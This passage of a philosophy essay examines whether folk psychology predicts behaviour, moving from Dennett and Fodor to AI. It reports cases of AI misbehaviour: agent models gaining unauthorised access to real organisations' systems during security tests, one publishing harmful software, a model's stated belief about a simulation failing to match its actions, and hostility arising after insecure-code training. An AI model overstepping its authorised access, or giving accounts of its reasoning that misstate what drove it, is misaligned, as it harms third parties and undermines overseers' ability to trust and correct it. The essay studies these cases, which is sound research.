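This argument from success has the same form as a diagnosis from symptoms, so it is only as strong as the case against other explanations. Dennett describes Fodor as taking the conclusion literally. On Fodor's view, an orderly process in the brain works through formulae in the language of thought, and people observe this process in one another, though slips and errors of observation partly hide it. Dewhurst points out that eliminative materialists also read folk psychology as a literal description of the mechanism, but expect neuroscience to prove it wrong.

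### Which successes count

Successful predictions based on roles and habits, such as that a waiter will bring a menu, provide little evidence about what is in anyone's head. Fodor needs successful predictions that depend on what the person believes, such as what a colleague will do when she wrongly thinks her train isn't running.

Describing something as having beliefs and desires can yield correct predictions without showing that it has them. Dennett jokes that one could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that. He also tells of an electrician who explained how to protect a water pump from lightning. The electrician said that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked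 into taking the second-best, so the answer is to make a better path more obvious. The advice is useful, but nobody concludes from it that lightning has desires.

People are much harder to predict than lightning, and Dennett grants that successfully predicting a system across a wide range of situations reveals something about how it works inside. A thermostat is so simple that the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. A machine that also looked for shivering people, understood spoken complaints and bought fuel from the cheapest dealer would have to be much more complex inside, and it would be hard to use for anything else. If beliefs and desires predict what a system does in thousands of different situations, its inner workings must somehow keep track of those situations.

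Fodor's conclusion is stronger than this. Dennett separates two claims that he thinks people confuse. The first, which he regards as beyond doubt, is that beliefs and desires pick out a real pattern in what people do. The second is that a pattern in the brain with roughly the same structure produces this behaviour. If the second claim is right, the belief that the wine is cold is an inner state with one part for "wine" and another for "cold".

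Dennett also took the second claim seriously. Giving a machine ten per cent more words to recognise can make it many times more complicated, yet the brain has a finite number of cells and keeps learning almost without limit. It must have some way of combining a limited set of parts in endless ways, and in 1981 human language was the only known model of such a system. But he summed up this argument as "what else could it be?", which is weak support if somebody later finds an alternative. Engineers have since built neural networks that converse fluently without programming an inner language into them. Training might still produce something like an inner language, but showing that it does would require evidence from inside the networks.

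### Order without a matching process

Aristotle described practical reasoning as a series of steps from a want and a belief to an action. For example, I want to stay dry, an umbrella will keep me dry, so I take an umbrella. The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, whom Dennett quotes, wrote in 1957 that his account would usually be absurd as a description of actual mental processes, but that it is interesting because it describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". Someone who grabs an umbrella on the way out may not have thought about it, but she would have left it behind if she had believed it was broken.

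Dennett explains this order in behaviour by arguing that evolution and learning favour designs that work, and that a design can follow a good rule without containing a statement of it. Birds' wings, for example, conform to the principles of aerodynamics, although nothing inside a bird states those principles.

He illustrates the point with his striped frames of dots. The program that made the original frames printed exact stripes and added random errors. Fodor sees the mind in the same way, as an exact process with noise added.

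Dennett then made similar stripes by nearly the opposite method. He scattered black dots around evenly spaced lines, more densely near each line, which gave blurred bands. Next, a simple program repeatedly picked three dots, one above another, and gave them all the colour of the majority. If 80% of the dots in an area are black, the majority is black about 90% of the time, and if 20% are black, about 10% of the time. This process gradually turned the blurred bands into stripes with fairly sharp edges.

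No line of the second program specifies ten black dots followed by ten white ones, but someone who bets on that pattern will usually win. The first program almost always puts an edge exactly after the tenth dot, while the second more often puts it one dot to either side. Dennett argues that someone who knows this can still sensibly use the simple pattern to organise the data.

Dennett and Churchland think that speech similarly makes mental states look more definite than they are. Words are separate items, so putting a vague leaning into words means making it definite. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and hears the reply, "Yes sir. How many?" Nobody wants a particular number of beans, but people often have to answer questions that are more precise than their wishes. Their answers then look like reports of equally precise inner states.

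A waiter can predict what a customer will eat whether Fodor is right about belief or Dennett and Churchland are. Dennett and Churchland's view implies that what people say they believe should often depend on how they are asked, while Fodor's implies that different questions should reveal the same underlying belief, apart from some noise.

### Models that fit loosely

Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, compares folk psychology to the models scientists use to study complicated systems. Biologists, for example, work out how natural selection would act in an imaginary population where only one gene matters, then use the result to think about real populations. Two biologists can share this model and disagree about how closely it resembles real populations. One may use it only to get predictions, while the other takes it to describe the actual causes. Godfrey-Smith calls a view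 of how a model represents its target a "construal".

Godfrey-Smith thinks that folk psychology itself is committed to nothing, and that people use one basic model of beliefs, desires, memories and fears with many different construals. A driver who asks whether the man in the next car wants to turn left needs to know only where the car will go, but jurors who ask whether a man feared for his life when he fired the fatal shot want to know what was going on inside him.

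If Godfrey-Smith's view is right, drivers' successful predictions support only the loose construal of folk psychology that driving requires, and give jurors little reason to trust their conclusions about a defendant's fear. Godfrey-Smith accepts that, on this view, many everyday remarks about what people believe are not definitely true or false. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar pointed out to him that people can use a sentence in several ways even if it has one definite meaning.

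Hochstein (2012), in *Minds, models and mechanisms*, classes folk psychology as a phenomenological model, which describes and predicts what a system does without breaking it into parts. A mechanistic model identifies the parts, their arrangement and what each one does. Engineers predict how water will flow through a pipe by treating it as a continuous fluid, although it consists of molecules. Scientists have to model the molecules when they study diffusion, but such a model would be a poor way to predict the flow through a pipe.

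The fluid model works because the movements of individual molecules average out, as they do in a gas. Something about the brain must likewise explain why folk psychology works, but people can use folk psychology without knowing the explanation.

A model can also describe part of a mechanism. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve. Hochstein, following the philosopher Carl Craver, classifies them as a phenomenological model and reports that Hodgkin and Huxley denied having explained the impulse. But The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* presents the equations as a good example of explanation, because they show sodium entering the cell quickly and potassium leaving slowly.

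### People who make themselves predictable

Another explanation of folk psychology's success is McGeer and Zawidzki's view that people shape one another's behaviour. Children learn to say what they want, give reasons and keep promises, and adults correct them when their actions don't match their words. A prediction based on what someone has said therefore works partly because that person tries to act accordingly.

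Dennett describes a similar effect on desires. The diner who asked for white Burgundy might have been happy with several other wines. But once he has said what he wants, he has an interest in getting exactly that, because he is a man of his word.

On this account, people's behaviour can be predicted from the rules they have learned. Drivers in Britain keep to the left because they have learned to, and anyone who knows the rule can predict that they will, without knowing how brains or engines work.

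Training cannot be the whole explanation, because folk psychology also works on animals that have never had to justify themselves. Dennett points out that people can design better traps by working out what an animal knows, prefers and wants to avoid. The training account is also compatible with Fodor's conclusion, because training has to change something in a child's brain, and the result could be the kind of inner states that Fodor describes.

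### Predicting mistakes

Stich (2011) argues in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* that Dennett's idealised version of folk psychology cannot predict people's mistakes, although people often can. Someone using Dennett's version starts from what a perfectly rational agent would do. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little change for a quarter, they should first suspect that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents, or that he wants to cheat. Stich says he would first suspect that the boy isn't yet good at sums.

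Stich also imagines Oscar, a safety engineer whose job is to stop any operation that might cause an explosion. Oscar's data logically imply an equation that all competent engineers recognise as a sign of trouble. But deriving the equation from the data requires a theorem that a mathematician proves only six months after the factory explodes. A perfectly rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs, and so would have stopped the operation. Anyone who knows what engineers can work out would predict that Oscar lets it go ahead.

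Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. Sometimes Dennett holds that predicting lapses requires the design stance, which would put much everyday prediction outside the intentional stance. At other times he lets predictors add what they have learned about human weaknesses to the rational ideal. Stich prefers the second reply but thinks the ideal is unnecessary, because people compare others with themselves. That would explain why they cope easily with familiar mistakes and struggle when someone reasons in a way they can't imagine doing themselves.

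Predicting a particular mistake takes some knowledge of the mechanism. A child who adds 47 and 38 and forgets to carry the one will get 75. A model that treats errors as random can allow for a wrong answer, but only someone with a rough idea of how the child does sums would predict 75. The most accurate version of folk psychology therefore includes a sketch of how memory, attention and reasoning work, but one far too rough to show whether the brain stores each belief as a separate item.

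### A table of replies and a broker's fingers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation without being intelligent. Its programmers store in it every sensible typed conversation that would fit into a set time, such as an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. A person could predict its replies by treating it as someone with beliefs about the topic, even though it only looks up stored lines.

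The machine shows that successful prediction doesn't guarantee the inner states Fodor describes. This is only a limited objection to his argument, because he claims only that such states are the best explanation, and nobody could build the machine. If there were 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 30 turns, it would need replies to 10⁹⁰ different sequences of remarks, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Anything that can converse that widely and fit inside a skull must work out its replies in a way that needs less storage, though not necessarily in a language of thought.

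In an example from Dennett that Stich discusses, Mary has two robot doubles, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's program works as Mary's mind does, while Sally's produces the same actions by a different method. Anyone who predicts actions from Mary's beliefs and desires will do equally well with all three. But Sally may pause at different moments and make different errors, and predicting these pauses and errors requires some knowledge of her program.

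Dennett imagines Martians who know the mechanism completely and can predict, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing level of the Dow Jones index. According to Dennett, they still miss that many other movements would have placed a stockbroker's order just as well. He compares them to someone who doesn't see that many different devices could serve as spark plugs in the same engine.

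This doesn't make the Martians' predictions less accurate. If the broker had used his other hand, they would have predicted those movements and their effect just as well. If they noticed, after enough such calculations, that the results were all the same, they would have discovered the pattern that people call ordering shares. Until then, they have to calculate the effect of each new way of placing the order from the beginning.

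### When the mechanism affects accuracy

Tide tables show how accurate predictions can be without a full description of the mechanism, and how they can fail. The makers of a table record the water level in a harbour over a long period, then describe it as a sum of regular waves:

height at time *t* = average level + Σ *A* cos(*ωt* + *φ*)

*A* is the size of each wave, *ω* is how fast it repeats and *φ* sets its timing. The makers get *ω* from astronomy, because the moon and sun drive the tides. They choose *A* and *φ* to fit the harbour's records, so they don't need to know how water moves around the bay.

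Suppose the largest wave raises the water 2 metres above average every 12 hours and 25 minutes. The town then builds a wall across most of the harbour mouth, which reduces the rise to 1.5 metres and delays it by 40 minutes. The old table will be wrong by up to 0.77 metres, enough to ground a boat, although it will still give the right interval between high tides.

The table's makers could correct it after measuring the new tides for a while. An engineer who understood how water flows through a gap could estimate the change before anyone built the wall. She would need to understand only the part of the mechanism that the wall affects, not the motion of every molecule.

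Craver, whom Hochstein quotes, imagines a model that perfectly predicts how healthy people form the tenses of verbs but can't predict what will happen if part of the brain is damaged. Folk psychology can fail in the same way. After a stroke on the right side of the brain, some people stop noticing things on their left. A hungry patient may leave the food on the left half of his plate, which will surprise a visitor who knows only that he wants to eat. A nurse who knows about the injury will expect this, and will also expect him to eat the rest if she turns the plate round. Once the visitor knows what the patient fails to notice, she can again predict his behaviour from his beliefs and desires.

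Dennett thinks that in some cases there is no fact about exactly what a person believes, just as no ordinary wiring diagram describes a partly melted amplifier. In such cases, learning more about the mechanism would not reveal exactly what the person believes, though it might still help predict what they will do.

Folk psychology has difficulty predicting the effects of interventions that bypass a person's reasons, as dopamine drugs can, but it is the natural way to predict the effects of interventions that change what people believe. Dennett gives the example of a restaurant that puts up a "Free Lunch" sign. The sign's effect depends more on what the words mean to passers-by than on the colour of the letters. It will attract people more reliably in New York than in Tokyo, because more of those who see it will form the right belief.

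A model that predicts accurately without describing the mechanism may also fail in conditions unlike those already observed. The Transmitter describes a neural network that predicted simulated planetary orbits very accurately. When its developers trained it further to infer the forces, its results implied different laws of gravity for different parts of the data, so it would be no use for planning a flight to the moon.

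People can sometimes predict behaviour better without a description of the mechanism. Those who failed to foresee obedience in Milgram's experiment underestimated the effect of an experimenter's orders, which they could have learned about by watching people. A partial description of the mechanism may not help much. The wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans, for example, is not enough on its own to predict how the worm will behave.

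### Accurate models that are hard to understand

Better prediction can even mean less understanding. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) examines models that relate the activity of neurons to what an animal sees or how it intends to move.

An early model of the motor cortex, which helps control movement, assumed that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires fastest when the intended movement is in that direction. To predict a movement, scientists add up the preferred directions, giving more weight to neurons that fire faster. If a "down" neuron fires 40 times a second and a "left" neuron fires 10 times, the predicted movement is about 14 degrees to the left of straight down. Some of the model's assumptions are false, but scientists used it for nearly three decades, and its predictions are easy to estimate.

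Neural networks trained on recordings from the same region do better. Users of a brain-controlled device reached targets faster with one of these networks than with a more advanced version of the simple approach. But the rule the network learned is implicit in the strengths of its connections, so its builders have to run it to find out how faster firing in one neuron would change the predicted movement.

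Chirimuuta finds the same contrast in research on vision. Simple models predict fairly well how cells in the eye respond to dots and bars of light, but they fail with natural images. Neural networks predict responses to new natural scenes much better. One network trained only on responses to random flicker, like the "snow" on an untuned television, still predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well. A model can therefore predict responses in some unfamiliar conditions even though nobody has used it to describe the mechanism.

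These networks capture the relation between what goes into a group of neurons and what comes out, not the brain's wiring, so they too predict behaviour without describing the parts. Chirimuuta argues that in cases like these the more accurate models will always be harder to understand, because the relation is so complicated, but she doesn't extend this to all of science. Crook and Kaestner dispute this trade-off between accuracy and understanding, though they agree that scientists can't make simple statements about every stage of a model complex enough for real-world tasks.

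Folk psychology shares the main advantage of the simple models, which is that people can see how a change in the facts would change the prediction. Fodor's host in Arizona can tell without calculation that if Fodor thought the lecture was on Wednesday, he would arrive a day late. A neural network might forecast Fodor's travel more accurately without helping anyone see this.

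## Predicting AI systems from beliefs and aims

Anyone playing against Dennett's chess computer knew from the start that it was built to win. The AI systems people use now are far less specialised. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent built on such a model can also take actions, for example running programs or using websites, and may take hundreds of steps without human help.

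People already predict AI systems from beliefs and aims. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a programmer who decides that his confused AI assistant thinks he is using one software tool when he is really using another. He adds a sentence to say so and tries again. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that when a model invents a name and uses it to refer to something, it is easier to explain this by the model's beliefs and intentions than by the details of how it works.

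These examples suggest that folk psychology can predict AI systems well and with little effort. According to the first two premises of the trade-off argument, it does the same for people. But the examples don't show how often such predictions are correct.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder devised a test that does. If a model behaves as though it has a belief, an observer should be able to estimate the strength of that belief from some of its answers, then use this one number to predict its other answers. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains:

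- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given facts such as age, weight and other illnesses
- whether a certain player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is secretly a werewolf, given the game so far
- which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average response

Of the 16 answers collected for each case, three were about likelihood: a probability, a choice between ranges of probability, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

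Twelve of those decisions were four decisions, each worded in three ways. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another stated that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A third offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Anyone who cares only about the average result should say yes to all three when the probability is above 20%, and no when it is below.

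The formula for a yes-or-no decision is

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

where *z* is the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each kind of decision from a separate set of cases. They required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

Suppose α is 4.16 and β is 3. The model is then equally likely to answer yes or no when *z* is 0.2, so it acts as if its threshold were 20%. If *z* is 0.3, it answers yes 83% of the time, and if *z* is 0.1, only 8% of the time. With a larger β, the change from no to yes would be more abrupt.

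For each new case, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would give a concordance of 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). Scores were much lower for less capable models and generally rose with capability.

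One hidden number per case seems to be enough. Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two and another with a more flexible curve, and neither predicted noticeably better.

They then tried to predict answers to unfamiliar kinds of question. They fitted the formula to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted answers to the third, did the same with the three domains, or did both at once. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate, partly because the wording affected those models more. They often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent instruction about probability.

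The method can also need very little data. For the best models, asking for a single probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers. An observer can therefore predict most of what such a model will decide about a patient by asking it one question, without knowing anything about the network.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that nobody can safely extrapolate from tests of a large neural network, because the only full theory of it is a list of billions of connection strengths. Worden compares such a network to a calculator that looks up every product in a vast table of unknown origin. If it gets 120 multiplications right, we learn only about those 120. Smolin and Wilder's results count against the strong form of this claim, since they extrapolated to new questions and were mostly right. But Worden is right that tests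 like theirs give no guarantee, because a model that is predictable on average may still give a disastrous answer to a slightly different prompt.

Another objection is that models can't be fully rational. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that works by predicting the next word must give inconsistent probabilities, so someone could offer it a set of bets on which it would lose whatever happened. People's probabilities are inconsistent too, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and that doesn't stop others from predicting what they will do. Prediction depends on how large the inconsistencies are, and in these tests they were small for the strongest models.

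### Why aims are harder to ascribe than beliefs

Every question in Smolin and Wilder's test was about something either true or false, and each decision was separate. The prompts usually supplied the aim by stating the threshold or the payoffs. The results are therefore good evidence about ascribing beliefs to models, but they provide little evidence about desires and none about aims that an agent pursues for hours.

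Smith and colleagues explain that this gap matters because someone who knows two of three things about an agent (its beliefs, desires and actions) can usually make a reasonable guess about the third. Observers can almost take an animal's desires for granted, since animals want food, safety and mates. If a hungry dog walks past an unattended sausage, it probably hasn't noticed it. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, so an observer who sees only what a model does must guess its beliefs and aims together, and many combinations will fit. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) found suggestive but not decisive evidence that models have stable dispositions to pursue goals.

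The default assumption is that a model wants to follow its prompt. This often predicts its behaviour correctly, but the prompt can be ambiguous. Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, answered that they were, which looks like a lie. But it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers followed prompts of this kind by telling the model that it could stop role-playing and asking it about itself, it almost always dropped the role. We can predict this better by assuming that the model is writing fiction than by assuming that it is trying to deceive the President.

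When a prompt simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the same follow-up rarely worked. Gemini kept describing itself as Qwen unless Smith and colleagues gave it convincing evidence or pressed it very hard. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it gave up the pretence more easily. They conclude that the plain statement had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

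Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs starts from what a person has experienced. A single sentence would not outweigh that experience and convince someone that he was somebody else. In a conversation, a model has little to go on except its training and the text it is given, so a better rule for models may be that they believe what the prompt says if that is plausible.

A model's next actions can sometimes reveal that we ascribed the wrong belief or aim to it. Smith and colleagues examined a test in which the user asks a multiple-choice question, says that the right answer would help him build a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which suggests that it was trying to trick him. However, it then frequently explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan, which someone trying to trick him would have hidden. It may have been trying to refuse while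 still obeying the instruction to give one letter.

### Whether a belief belongs to the model, the conversation or the persona

If one prompt makes Gemini say it is Qwen and another doesn't, it is unclear what "Gemini believes" refers to. A single model takes part in huge numbers of conversations at once, and what it learns in one doesn't normally affect the others.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review proposals about what in an AI system we should treat as having beliefs and desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman suggested in 2025 that we should look for whatever we can predict well by ascribing a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires to it, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. They don't think the model as a whole qualifies, because it behaves too differently in different conversations. The computer running it is no better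 a candidate, because one conversation may move from a machine in New York to another in Texas, and each machine may handle many conversations at the same time.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers ascribes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to a thread of conversation with its memory. He uses these terms to leave open whether models have real minds. On his view, the thread survives even if the company switches to a different model halfway through.

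Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models partway through a text matters for prediction. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and researchers found signs inside the network that it had settled on "rabbit" before it began the line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would have the same text but not the same plan, and might end the line with "habit". Someone predicting the last word would therefore need to know about the switch.

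An observer can also ascribe beliefs to a persona, a stable character that a model can adopt in many conversations. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it began to express hostility to humans and give deceptive advice on unrelated subjects. An observer might have expected this if they thought the training had changed the model's character, but not if they thought it had only taught the model a bad coding habit.

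Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answers depend on the particular conversation. They had two models reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, but answers from the same conversation usually predicted them better. An observer can therefore start from what is known about the model and adjust for what has happened in the conversation, much as people combine a friend's usual opinions with the news that the friend has just heard.

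### Where expectations formed on people mislead

Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly count the coffee mugs in a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be a mistake to expect the same of a model. The study tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

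Some of that fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But people don't usually count four mugs correctly and then get the next picture wrong. One correct answer to an easy question is good evidence that a person will keep getting such questions right, but weaker evidence that a model will, especially if the question involves a picture, since 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception.

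Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a wrong answer from a leading model would be surprising, so their figures don't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks. The figures may also soon be out of date. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the leading models had improved significantly on these questions in the previous six months.

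Models can also be more predictable than people. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares one-word answers from 105 models with the first answers people gave, in 20 categories such as "a fruit". On average, the most popular answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. In one category, 95% of the models said "oak", compared with 31% of people. The models are therefore easy to predict for someone who knows their most popular answers, though assuming that they vary as much as people do would lead to large errors.

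Knowledge of how models usually answer has to come from observing models. The models' most common answer matched people's in only five of the 14 categories with the fullest data on people. When asked to name a fruit, people said orange 14% of the time, but models said it in only 3 of 828 answers (0.4%). The people who predicted the results of Milgram's experiment had the same problem with base rates.

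### What models say and what they do

The models in Smolin and Wilder's test stated decisions, such as "screen this patient", but did not carry them out. Smith and colleagues point out that in an ordinary conversation there is no firm line between a model's statements and its actions, so if it contradicts itself, it is hard to tell which statement expresses its belief.

Researchers disagree about how well even these verbal decisions match a model's stated beliefs. Arka Pal and colleagues argued in 2025 that models' stated confidence doesn't align with their actions. In 2026 Khurram Yamin and colleagues proposed a way to check. If a model gives two groups of patients the same probability of disease, but chooses to screen only the group that turns out to be sicker, it must have used information missing from its stated belief. Smolin and Wilder applied a version of this check to the beliefs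 they had inferred and found little sign of such hidden information in highly capable models.

Agents allow a harder test because their actions can affect the world. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, a model was asked to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. Anthropic said the models did this because they believed the real targets were part of the simulation.

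In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, admitting that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Yet when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated about 1% of it as real.

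Anthropic then restarted the model from points in the record and changed what it saw. When Anthropic strengthened the signs of a real system shortly before the model committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, as before. When a line in the record stated outright that the system was real, the model never went ahead by the same route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

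The table compares these results with what an observer would have predicted from three different ascriptions.

| Ascription | Given stronger signs that the system is real | Told outright that the system is real |
|---|---|---|
| It believes it is in a simulation and wants to avoid real harm | Stops more often | Stops |
| It knows the system is real and wants to do harm | Carries on | Carries on |
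| It wants to finish the task, and only certainty of real harm will stop it | Carries on | Stops |
| *What it did* | Carried on as often as before | Stopped using that route |

The model's own account matches the ascription in the top row, which gave the wrong prediction about the stronger signs. A wish to do harm also fits badly with Anthropic's other findings that the model pursued only the task and never tried to hide what it had done. The ascription that fits best of the three is a strong aim to finish the task combined with too little concern about uncertain harm. However, it is easy to find an ascription that fits after seeing the results, and Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious.

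Even that ascription of beliefs and aims doesn't obviously explain one of Anthropic's results. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps, although the reminder was still in the record. A cruder rule, that the model tends to carry on with whatever it has just been doing, predicts this difference better. People use the same kind of rule when they predict what someone will do from that person's habits.

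Claude Opus 4.7 was easier to predict from its beliefs. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An observer who had worked out what Opus 4.7 believed about permission could have predicted that change, but would have been wrong to expect the same response from Mythos 5.

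In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The later models took such an action only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the result doesn't settle what they would do on a real system.

Asking a question predicted decisions about kidney patients well but was much less reliable here. When Anthropic paused the record and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when told in the question that its answer would be private. Anthropic learned more by rerunning the model with altered evidence, but this required a full record of the incident and many reruns. It is still far easier than the equivalent experiment on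 people, since nobody could have sent Milgram's volunteers back to the same moment with one sentence changed. Anthropic also examined the inside of the network and found weak evidence that the model's statements sometimes didn't match its internal state.

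## Predicting AI systems from their internal workings

After an incident like Anthropic's, a developer can recover every internal state the model had during it by running the recorded text through the model again. Neuroscientists can't recover a person's past brain states this way. This matters for the third premise of the trade-off argument, because much of the extra cost of using finer methods on people comes from measuring the brain, while measuring an AI system's internal states costs almost nothing.

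### A complete description that is not a shortcut

A network's weights are the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Together with the program that runs them, they describe the network completely. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes. The lower estimate given earlier for the connections in one human brain was 480 terabytes, 30,000 times as much. Anyone who has the weights, the input and the same random choices can run the model and get the output it will produce. For a single known input, the most detailed method therefore makes no errors and takes only as much computation as running the model.

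Running the model produces the behaviour itself, so it isn't a quicker way to predict that behaviour. Updating every cell in the Game of Life has the same limitation. To learn what an agent will do at its 300th step, a developer has to run the first 299 and simulate the websites and people the agent deals with.

Usually nobody knows in advance what input a model will get. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, which is too many to test even if only a tiny share of them make sense. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that testing a model's behaviour usually can't cover everything users might ask.

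Developers, then, lack a pattern in Dennett's sense, meaning a description that is far shorter than the list of weights but still predicts what the model will do with new inputs. There may be several good ones. Some researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to divide a network's activity into components, and the number of components depends on the settings they choose. Many see this as a problem because they expect to find one true set. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network need not have one, and that researchers should judge each division by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what the network does.

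Prediction is a demanding test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a component linked to refusing requests. Researchers had found it using text formatted as a chat, but it failed to generalise when they gave the same model web text.

### Checking whether a model still uses its usual method

Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would answer unfamiliar versions of a question correctly. In one of their tasks, the model must say whether an item's price falls between two limits. A simple program would check whether the price is above the lower limit, check whether it is below the upper one, and answer yes if both are true.

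Researchers test whether a network works in a similar way by swapping parts of its internal state between questions. Suppose the limits are $5 and $10 and the item costs $12, so the answer is no. The researchers replace part of the state with the same part from a question where the price was below the upper limit. If that part carries the result of the upper-limit check, the answer should change to yes. They use a search program to find the part of the state where swaps most reliably produce the expected answer.

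The method that predicted best, counterfactual simulation, uses these swaps to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly. For example, if a new question gives prices in lira, the researchers copy the relevant part of the model's internal state on that question into its processing of several dollar questions that it answered correctly. If the resulting answers match the simple program's output, the model has probably carried out the check properly, and the researchers predict that its answer to the lira question is right. Value probing, which needs less computation, trains a simple classifier to read the result of the check from the internal state, and predicts an error when the classifier's confidence is low.

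The team tested these methods on Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, with five tasks:

- working out who receives something in a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to …"
- the question about prices
- recalling facts
- answering multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects
- following an instruction to behave as if it had forgotten the Harry Potter books

They compared the new methods with two older ones. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own output. The other trains a classifier on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones, without determining what that part of the state does.

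They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gets 1. Suppose a method scores three right answers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones at 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

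On familiar inputs, the best methods were about equally good. Averaged over the five tasks, counterfactual simulation scored 0.90, the older classifier 0.88 and confidence 0.80. The differences were larger when the team changed details that should not affect the answer. Over ten such tests, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods and scored highest in eight of the tests. The table shows four of the ten, with the best version of the confidence score in each.

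| What changed | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Older classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency format in the price question | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Language of the names in the sentence about giving | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | over 0.99 |
| Distracting text added to exam questions | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
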